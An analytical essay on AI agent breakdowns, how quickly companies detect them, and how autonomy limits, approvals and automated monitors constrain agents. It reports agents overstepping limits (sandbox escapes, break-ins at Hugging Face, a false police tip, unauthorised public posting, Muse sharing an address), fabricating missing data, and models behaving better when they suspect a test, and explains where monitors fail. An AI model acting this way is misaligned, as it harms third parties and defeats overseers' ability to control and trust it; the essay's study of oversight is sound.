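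These nights count as breakdowns because the two agents in charge of a snack business stopped attending to it. Unlike Sonnet's and Haiku's breakdowns, these started without a setback. In the published messages, the agents congratulate the business on its success, and praise from one prompted stronger praise from the other. As far as Anthropic reports, the agents sent nothing to outsiders and accused nobody. A stronger model than the one that wrote to the FBI could therefore still neglect its job for most of a night, though it produced praise rather than accusations.

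Claudius's response to shoplifting is a closer comparison with the FBI run. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed to message the unknown thieves and demand payment. Then it tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Its first ideas were bad but much milder than a complaint to the FBI, and one correction was enough, though it helped that a person was there to make it.

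Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedure. Its staff made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became realistic. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. A separate agent took over custom clothing, which Anthropic thinks worked because the two agents had clearly different jobs. Firmer instructions largely ended the manager's nightly rambling.

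Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic could have tested this by running the old model, Sonnet 3.7, with the new tools and instructions for a month. The new procedures would probably have helped the old model too, since looking up a price before quoting it is a simple task.

The improvement also depended on who the customers were. Anthropic admits that its own staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. When the company lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the agents failed through gullibility rather than a breakdown. They ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, purchases that ruined the business, according to Futurism.

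### Measuring when a breakdown begins

Money is an indirect measure of coherence, and anecdotes can't show how often models break down. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried to detect breakdowns automatically. They ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They planned 23,760 runs, with each model trying each task three times in each of two set-ups, and ended up with 23,392.

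Their detector ignores what the agent writes and looks only at which tools it uses. It takes the last five tool calls and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over different tools:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero when all five calls use the same tool and highest when all five use different ones. The detector marks the start of a breakdown at the first step where entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. The idea is that an agent that has lost its plan will jump between tools.

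| Last five tool calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| read, read, read, read, read | 0 | No |
| read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 | No |
| read, write, search, read, write | 1.52 | No |
| read, search, write, run, read | 1.92 | Yes |

Five calls can produce only seven different entropy values, and none lies between 1.52 and 1.92. In practice, then, the threshold means that the agent used at least four different tools in five calls. A competent programmer might do that at the start of a job by listing the files, reading one, looking something up and running the tests. An agent that makes the same useless call forever scores zero, even though Khanal and colleagues name such looping as a typical sign of a breakdown. (A separate rule in their program stops a run when an agent repeats an identical call three times within six steps.)

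The detector would probably have missed both famous vending runs. Haiku's routine of emailing the supplier and waiting for the next day uses two tools, which gives at most 0.97 bits. Sonnet wrote its federal crime log without calling any tool.

The table shows the share of runs that the detector flagged for agents without an extra notebook, grouped by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Very long tasks completed | Up to 5 min | 5 to 30 min | 30 to 120 min | Over 2 hours |
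|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.8% | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 66.7% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Four other models | 34.3% to 55.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that the strongest models break down the most. They explain that strong models try elaborate strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, while weak ones follow a simple routine and fail. Part of this explanation doesn't fit their entropy measure, because they describe a spiralling agent as repeatedly calling the same tool with small changes, which would lower the entropy.

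Kimi K2.5's results are the more serious problem for the conclusion. It completed as many of the very long tasks as DeepSeek V3, but the detector flagged only 4% of its runs on those tasks, compared with 19% of DeepSeek's. Ability alone can't explain that gap. A more mundane explanation fits most of the results in the table, which is that strong models use a wider range of tools and the detector responds to that range. Testing this would require reading a sample of flagged and unflagged runs from each model to check whether the agents had actually lost track of the task.

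The study doesn't show that better models break down more, nor does it support the hope that they break down less. It includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it doesn't test escalation because its tasks have no supplier to threaten.

It also found that most models' success rates fell faster with task length than they would if each step failed independently, which suggests that one mistake tends to lead to more. On long tasks, six of the ten models did worse when given a notebook for recording observations, and the rest did about the same. Opus 4.8's dozen overlapping strategy notes may have hurt it in the same way.

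### What a clean test score proves

A well-known Anthropic test measures a different kind of escalation, which is how often an agent attempts blackmail. The agent handles a fictional company's email and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic reports that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 on tried to blackmail him.

This may be good evidence that training can remove a dangerous behaviour, but Haiku 4.5 often recognised such tests, according to its system card. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its score is weak evidence of what it would do with a real executive.

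Suppose a model completes 299 test runs without misconduct, which seems to put its true rate below 1%. If it recognises the test in two runs out of three and always behaves well when it does, only about 100 runs are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and they are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. If it recognises the test in every run, the score puts no limit on the real rate. Even the 3% figure may be too low, because a model is most likely to miss the test when the temptation is subtle, and it might have behaved well in those cases anyway.

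Recognizing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it thought collusion was probably against the rules, which suggests it was avoiding a penalty more than being honest. A bad score in a vending simulation may therefore overstate how badly the model would treat real customers. Relying on this would be unwise, since Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

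The problem is growing. Claude Fable 5.2 spent its whole simulated year wondering whether someone was testing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. Its suspicions were largely correct, but it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th.

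Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

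The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, and Anthropic had good reason to train against this behaviour after the break-ins. But the model with the best score is also the one most inclined to suspect a test, so some of the fall may come from the model recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic could estimate how much by comparing the escape rate in runs where the model wrote that it suspected a test with the rate in runs where it didn't. This would miss suspicions the model didn't write down, which is one reason to study its internal computations as well.

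A perfect score also covers only the behaviour the test was built to provoke. Haiku 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test, but it later sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

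## Whether a breakdown is noticed before it does harm

Since a clean test score guarantees so little, operators also depend on noticing bad behaviour when it happens. Someone has to read the agent's log before the action takes effect. People who see breakdowns as harmless worry little about this because breakdowns are conspicuous, but that only makes them easier to spot for someone who is already reading the log.

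### How much warning a breakdown gives

Dramatic language is easy to detect automatically. A few lines of code could hold back any outgoing email that is mostly in capitals, threatens legal action or is addressed to law enforcement. That would have stopped the FBI complaint and all of Haiku's threats, including the businesslike 30-day notices. It would also delay some legitimate emails, but a vending business sends few that would meet these criteria.

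Breakdowns also take time to build. Sonnet first looked for emergency contacts about 170 messages before it wrote to the FBI. At roughly 9 to 18 seconds a message, a monitor would have had 25 to 50 minutes of warning. That is plenty of time for a program that checks the log every few minutes, but a person who looks at it once a day would probably have seen the warning too late.

Ordinary safeguards have stopped much less conspicuous acts. A spam filter caught the false tip in Philadelphia, a reviewer at Andon Labs rejected the email to MIT, and a person had to approve the $5 MacBooks. These cases support the view that people often stop agents in time, but the safeguards did not depend on the agents behaving dramatically. The reviewer, for example, would have read a calm email just as carefully.

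Outsiders sometimes notice too. Several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around Anthropic's limit on web address length, and the operator of one service wrote in about it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026). The public site where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

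In other cases, agents' outbursts were obvious in the logs, but nobody acted on them. Anthropic's internal research model produced an outburst of capitals and skull emojis, and Anthropic found the incident only when it searched its old records in July 2026. Digital Trends (2026) describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face celebrated on their message board with "BOOM!" and "Whoa!". It adds that OpenAI staff had reportedly seen warning signs in the company's agents weeks earlier, but neither those signs nor the agents' messages prevented the attack.

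### How long companies took to find out

The detection lag is the time between an agent's action and when the responsible people learn of it. The people affected may learn of it even later. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Incident | Action | Discovery by the company | Notice to those affected | Action to discovery | Action to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 81 days |
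| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed it first, by 16 July | 7 to 9 days | 5 days at most |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | 84 days |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |
| A fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests | January | August | Unknown | 6 to 8 months | Unknown |

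Some of these dates are more reliable than others. Those for Philadelphia come from a police statement reported by CBS News. The blog Freedom Bunker notes that a footnote in Anthropic's report gives 8 October for the notice to police. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company alerted the department on 7 October and met with it the next day, which may explain the difference. The date of the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The least certain dates are those for the Medicare incident, in which an OpenAI research agent got round blocks on a website with statistics about Australia's public health insurance. They rest on Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to the AI companies.

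Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives first-hand dates for the three break-ins, which are the best evidence of why the lags are so long. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence of it had been in the logs for about three months, and Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's announcement.

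Even so, the search of 141,006 test runs missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, as Anthropic later admitted. The fourth incident was in that set. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* confirms that the incident happened in January and that Anthropic did not discover it until August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as severe. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. At a large company, then, a program has to read the logs, and people see only what the program picks out.

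When a company does not check its agent's log, the people affected are poorly placed to notice a breakdown themselves, because they cannot see the log. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a test flight that crashes onto people who were not aboard. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, and Anderson reports that the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

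US officials said on 9 October that AI companies must now notify affected parties and fix security incidents that involve their models, according to Ghaffary. Such a rule can shorten only the time between discovery and notice. In the Philadelphia case, that was nine of the 81 days, and the other 72 passed before Anthropic knew of the incident.

### Reading the log in time

How much a late discovery matters depends on how long the action can be undone. Suppose an operator can undo an action for D hours and reads the log every T hours. If the action happens at a random moment between two readings, the chance of catching it in time is D/T, or 100% if D is at least T. An operator who can cancel an order within 24 hours and reads the log once a week will catch about one bad order in seven. If the operator reads it daily, they will catch all of them, provided the orders are recognisable as mistakes.

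Nobody can recall an email once it has reached a stranger's mailbox, so checking the agent's work more often leaves no more time to prevent the harm. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent apologised for removing another member from a gym waiting list but could not put that person back.

Irreversible actions have to be checked before the tool call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program, added to the company's tests after the break-ins, that checks actions before they run. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

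Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three break-ins it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A separate set, which ships with its coding agent to block dangerous actions, would have stopped two of the three. The monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this claim as true.

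That last result matters for breakdowns because an agent that has misread its situation will describe it sincerely and often plausibly. A monitor that saw only Haiku's first letters would see a customer asking for goods he had paid for, and would have to check whether the goods were in the storeroom to detect the mistake. It could recognise "TOTAL LEGAL DESTRUCTION" as a breakdown without that check, but by then the supplier would have been receiving threats for weeks.

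A monitor that checks one action at a time can also miss the combined effect of many actions over a long run. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post its results only on Slack. The model spent over an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI says it discovered the problem because the model's use was limited and monitored, but by then the results were already public. It has since built a monitor that evaluates the whole run and can end the session.

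Quiet errors like the false tip are even harder to notice, because no complaints build up before them. *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila*, a Czech article from Refresher, describes a case published by OpenAI in which a model used an access key without permission and then made up the data it was missing. Invented numbers look like real ones, so a reader would have to check them against a source.

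The claim that people easily catch dramatic episodes is about right for an operator whose software checks every outgoing action, but mostly wrong for one who keeps logs and expects to notice problems. It also gives no reason to think people will catch a mistake that an agent makes while remaining polite.

### METR's 44 cases

Collections of incidents might show more generally how often agents misbehave and get caught. Of the two main collections, METR's is graded more carefully. By June 2026 it held 44 cases: the 24 from public sources, 18 from METR's own tests and two that companies shared anonymously. METR's testers had found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating and picked the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. They left out tests designed to provoke misconduct.

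METR grades each case on two scales, defined in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness concerns the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers those that would resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier by how hard it would be for a person to do the same thing, or to discover it.

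Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". One agent designed an exploit that would delete itself after running, to avoid checks on the files, but the agent's transcript survived.

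This supports the view that people can catch misbehaving agents, but it depends heavily on the condition "if applied". Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises METR's findings that agents inside AI companies often have permissions like those of human employees, and that METR knows of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what they do. The sample is also biased towards cases that are easy to catch. If an agent did erase its logs, METR would have nothing to catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

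### The Loss of Control Observatory

The other collection, the Loss of Control Observatory, is much larger and looser. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Since November 2025 it has searched posts on X for cases with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour by an AI system. Some of the agents it lists pretended to be their users, or copied a user's writing style to give themselves permission for something.

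The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in all. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2026), published on the obscure website 0dev, gives the most exact figures, with 306 incidents in July, a rise of 93.67%, and a total of 1,664 by August. The percentage is at least consistent with the July count, since it implies a whole number of incidents in June (158). The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the July figures a surge and says the Observatory's findings point to worsening deception.

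That reading goes further than the numbers allow. The number of reports is a product of four things:

reports = runs × misbehaviour per run × share that someone notices × share of those that reach the Observatory

A rise in any of these factors raises the total. If people ran 25% more agents in July and posted about 55% more of what they noticed, reports would rise by a factor of 1.25 × 1.55 = 1.94, which matches the July increase without any change in how agents behave. Both percentages are invented but plausible. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and Anthropic announced its own incidents on 30 July. Such news makes people more likely to post about an agent that has annoyed them.

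The total is just as hard to interpret without the number of runs. 1,664 incidents would be about one in 6,000 runs if people ran agents 10 million times over the period, and about one in six million if they ran them 10 billion times. Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory considers its figures an underestimate, which is very likely true, since an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it. But an undercount in every month doesn't show whether the rate is going up.

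Software developers posted most of this year's cases, so the collection is better evidence about coding agents than about agents that run shops or answer letters. It also overrepresents dramatic behaviour, because a funny outburst makes a better post than a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

A collection like this can still show what kinds of misbehaviour occur. It can also show that they occur outside tests, as Tommy Shaffer-Shane, who oversees the Observatory, points out. Most of the Observatory's incidents caused no significant harm, though a growing share get a higher severity rating for deception or misalignment. But neither collection measures breakdowns. METR counts agents that knowingly exceeded their limits, and the Observatory looks for scheming. Sonnet's email to the FBI would probably qualify for neither collection, because Sonnet sincerely thought it was the victim of a crime.

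### Rates that have a denominator

A few published figures do show what share of runs were affected. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. Freedom Bunker reports that 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, contained unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in late July. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

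The Institute's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, even though both concern hacking tests and Mythos 5 was involved in both. Much of the gap arises because the Institute counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions into real organisations and divided by every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's figure also depends on how thorough its search was, and that search had already missed one set of transcripts.

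The share of runs affected can also be much higher than the share of responses. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found this earlier model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce thousands in a run. If each of 1,000 responses independently had a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, the chance of at least one circumvention in the run would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. Such acts probably cluster in a few bad runs, which would make the share of runs affected lower.

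Even a well-defined rate measured in tests may not hold in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's researchers had expected the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one would misbehave.

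Only the companies that run the models have logs of both the misbehaviour and the uneventful runs. METR wants them to track incidents systematically, The Decoder reports. In August, the US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter on 2 September that the company's reply did not address the question.

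## How much an agent should be allowed to do without asking

An operator who might not notice a breakdown in time can require the agent to ask before it acts. How often it has to ask is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as separate from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent that must ask before every step therefore has less autonomy than one that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised.

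### From operator to observer

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An agent could run a vending business at any of the five. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to rate the risk of companies' own agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

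| User's role | How the shop runs | What a breakdown could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The owner runs the shop and calls on the agent to draft an email or compare prices | Produce a wild draft, which the owner deletes |
| 2. Collaborator | Owner and agent divide the work, and the owner can take over any task | Send some bad letters until the owner, who works on the same orders, steps in |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and runs the business and asks the owner for advice; the owner can pause it | Steer the whole business by a false belief, though its questions would soon sound odd |
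| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the owner only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Anything that needs no sign-off, and anything the owner approves without reading |
| 5. Observer | The owner can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else | Continue until someone uses the switch |

The Vending-Bench agents worked at level 5. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but accept that it may be justified in a closed environment such as a simulation. Sonnet and Haiku were running in a simulation.

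Levels 4 and 5 differ most when an agent gets stuck. A level 4 agent asks its user for help, while a level 5 agent keeps trying until it solves the problem or finds a way round it. Sonnet searched for a support team before it wrote to the FBI, so it might well have used a real contact if it had been given one. Haiku thought a supplier had kept its goods, and never that it was stuck, so even at level 4 it might have sent every letter without consulting anyone. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval.

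A safer design takes that decision away from the agent by having the software hold certain actions until a person approves them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines its levels this way. At level A2, no consequential action goes ahead without approval, and at A3 the agent acts alone within set limits.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risk increases as people hand over more control. Language models make false statements that look correct. A reader can discard a wrong answer, but when a model picks tools, the same error can lead to a wrong action, and errors compound over many steps. People who trust the system too much make the damage worse. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents are also more helpful, but they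 prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Their ban is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they define a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. The Vending-Bench agents could only choose among tools that other people had written, which puts them one level lower, so the ban would not have covered the run in which an agent wrote to the FBI. The argument behind the ban still applies to that run, because it was a chain of compounding errors. The term also causes confusion elsewhere. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although a simulated vending agent is one by Feng's definition.

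The founders of Andon Labs expect the opposite of what Mitchell and colleagues want. In *Autonomous Organizations*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Backlund predicted that companies will have no incentive to keep people in the loop when agents work a thousand times faster. Petersson added that people become bottlenecks so quickly that automating only part of a business gains little. Since they think full autonomy is coming, they want to find out early what goes wrong. Petersson suggested that future models could be tested in a few closely monitored businesses like theirs before general release, because simulations reveal too little about a new model and releasing a dangerous one to everyone at once would be reckless.

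In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Andon's staff still rejected emails and approved purchases in the real shops. They differ on whether human control can last under commercial pressure. That pressure is real for agents that work in large numbers at high speed, like the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in its hacking test, but it is much weaker for a snack shop. At the pace of Vending-Bench 2, having a person check after every 100 messages would mean 30 to 60 checks a year, or roughly one a week. Chatty customers would raise that number, but an owner could still keep up. A forecast that other companies will give up human review is not a reason for this owner to do so.

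Many users follow a different principle and give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study, people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions or more. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users have moved from approving actions towards watching the agent, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* explains that they step in when something looks unusual.

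The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust" and concluded that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true of typical tasks, but a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the same calculation as for the vending runs, 750 sessions without a serious incident are consistent with a rate of up to 0.4% per session, or one in 250. At that upper rate, someone who starts ten sessions a day would have an incident every 25 days on average.

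An agent's track record also applies only to the model that produced it. An operator who had learned to trust Claude Opus 4.7 with a vending business would have been unpleasantly surprised by Opus 4.8, which paid far more to fraudulent wholesalers. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would hold only for one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew it after a change. An owner can apply the same rule informally by going back to frequent approvals for a few weeks whenever the model changes.

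### What people catch when they approve

Level 4 is safer than level 5 only if the approver reads the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's older post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests are for harmless commands, so users might approve this many even if they read every one.

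To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

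The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. An owner risking their own money might do better. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit. If a shop owner has to approve every email, the 30-day notice of legal action might arrive after 50 orders for crisps, when the owner has almost stopped reading.

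Anthropic's remedy is to have a program handle most approvals. In its auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those within the project without approval. Another language model checks everything else. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block, then reasons more carefully if that decision was to block. When Anthropic gave this checker the same dangerous commands as the testers, it blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed. A tired human reviewing what the checker allowed would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

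These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, but it has also reported a less favourable result. The checker missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted in real work. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote at the time that the program was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

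The full check causes little delay. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, and the agent usually loses one attempt before it finds another way.

Anthropic built the checker for coding, but its design suggests how a similar one would treat a vending agent. The checker receives the user's instructions and the agent's tool calls, but nothing else the agent writes or reads. Anthropic left out the agent's own text so that it could not sway the checker toward a bad decision. The checker would therefore never receive a story about stolen fees. Given only an instruction to run a vending machine and an email to the FBI, it would probably block the email. It would probably allow Haiku's first letters, as would any monitor that can't check the storeroom.

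People pay more attention to some requests than to others. When Claude Code presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them. That rate must partly reflect taste, and Anthropic does not report whether users reject the right plans. Still, an owner would probably read one weekly plan of orders and prices more carefully than 50 separate emails. The drawback is a single longer wait. If the owner answers messages twice a day, 12 hours apart, a plan that arrives at a random time waits six hours on average.

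Waiting is also a risk for an agent prone to breakdowns. The nuclear payment crisis began after about half an hour of waiting. A shop that makes its agent wait six hours for an answer should stop calling the model until the answer comes, so that the agent doesn't spend the time writing about the lack of a reply.

### "Allow Always"

A person can also understand most of a request and still approve more than they meant to. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, shop and negotiate for its user. Matt Robb, who reviews technology on YouTube, had it sell a Logitech keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse asked for permission to message buyers, either once or permanently. Robb chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's Czech account, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

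Muse lowered the price from CA$15 to CA$10 without asking him, as Lautier, in *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur*, describes. It sent the buyer Robb's address and agreed to a pickup that evening. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the rest from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. At 9:27 an automatic reply told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was unavailable. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to him in Robb's name before it told Robb anything. (Mint puts the accepted offer at $600, but the screenshots show a keyboard listed for CA$15.)

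Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location. He expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). When he went through the records with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta's David Singleton said the company had found "no breach of privacy controls". This is consistent with Robb's account, because Muse stayed within a permission that was wider than he had realised. On the A0 to A4 scale, one click had moved Muse from A2 to A3 for every future message to a buyer.

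Muse did not break down. But if it had lost track of the sale and started threatening the buyer, it could have sent the threats under the same permission. Robb had only seen Muse in a good state, but a standing approval applies whatever state the agent is in later.

Whether Muse asked its user first also depended on the type of action. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that Muse has its user allow or deny each purchase. It would therefore ask before spending CA$10 on a keyboard, yet it invited a stranger to its user's door without asking.

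Meta plans to make the permission request clearer. This would cause no delay, but people who approve by habit may still not read it. According to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address, finalised a sale deal*, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse promised to comply. But Muse could ignore this instruction, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. If Meta's software enforced it, every sale would have to wait for Robb, and he would lose some buyers who wanted to come the same evening. For a CA$10 keyboard, that seems acceptable. Robb also proposed that Meta label automatic messages "Sent By Muse", which would cause no delay and would give buyers a reason to double-check. The reports mention no test of any of these remedies.

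### How long an agent runs

An agent's autonomy depends on how long it runs as well as what it is permitted to do. Breakdowns build up over a long run, so an agent that stops after ten minutes is safer than one with the same permissions that continues all night. Sonnet's search for emergency contacts came roughly half an hour to an hour into its run. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before handing back to the user) is about 45 seconds, far too short for such a breakdown. But jc-aiwiki reports that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and Anthropic now promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours.

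Anthropic's auto mode already puts one limit on long runs. If it blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, a person has to approve the agent's actions again. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends the run. The rule adds no delay until it applies, but Anthropic has not reported a separate test of how much harm it prevents.

This rule would not have helped in Vending-Bench, because the simulation accepted every email, which left no blocks to count. A shop needs to count something else, such as messages to the same supplier about the same order. A limit of three would have stopped Haiku on the third day of a correspondence that went on for weeks, and the owner would then have had to check the storeroom. The same limit would also have delayed a legitimate dispute until the owner dealt with it.

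Vending-Bench did nearly the reverse, automatically reminding the model to continue after every message without a tool call. Petersson said in the interview that this repetitive input may be one reason the models failed, though he thought a model confused by it is a long way from superintelligence. A real operator could count the messages without tool calls and stop the agent after a few. That would have cut short o3-mini's 1,300 idle messages and Sonnet's federal crime log, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the email to the FBI, which was a valid tool call.

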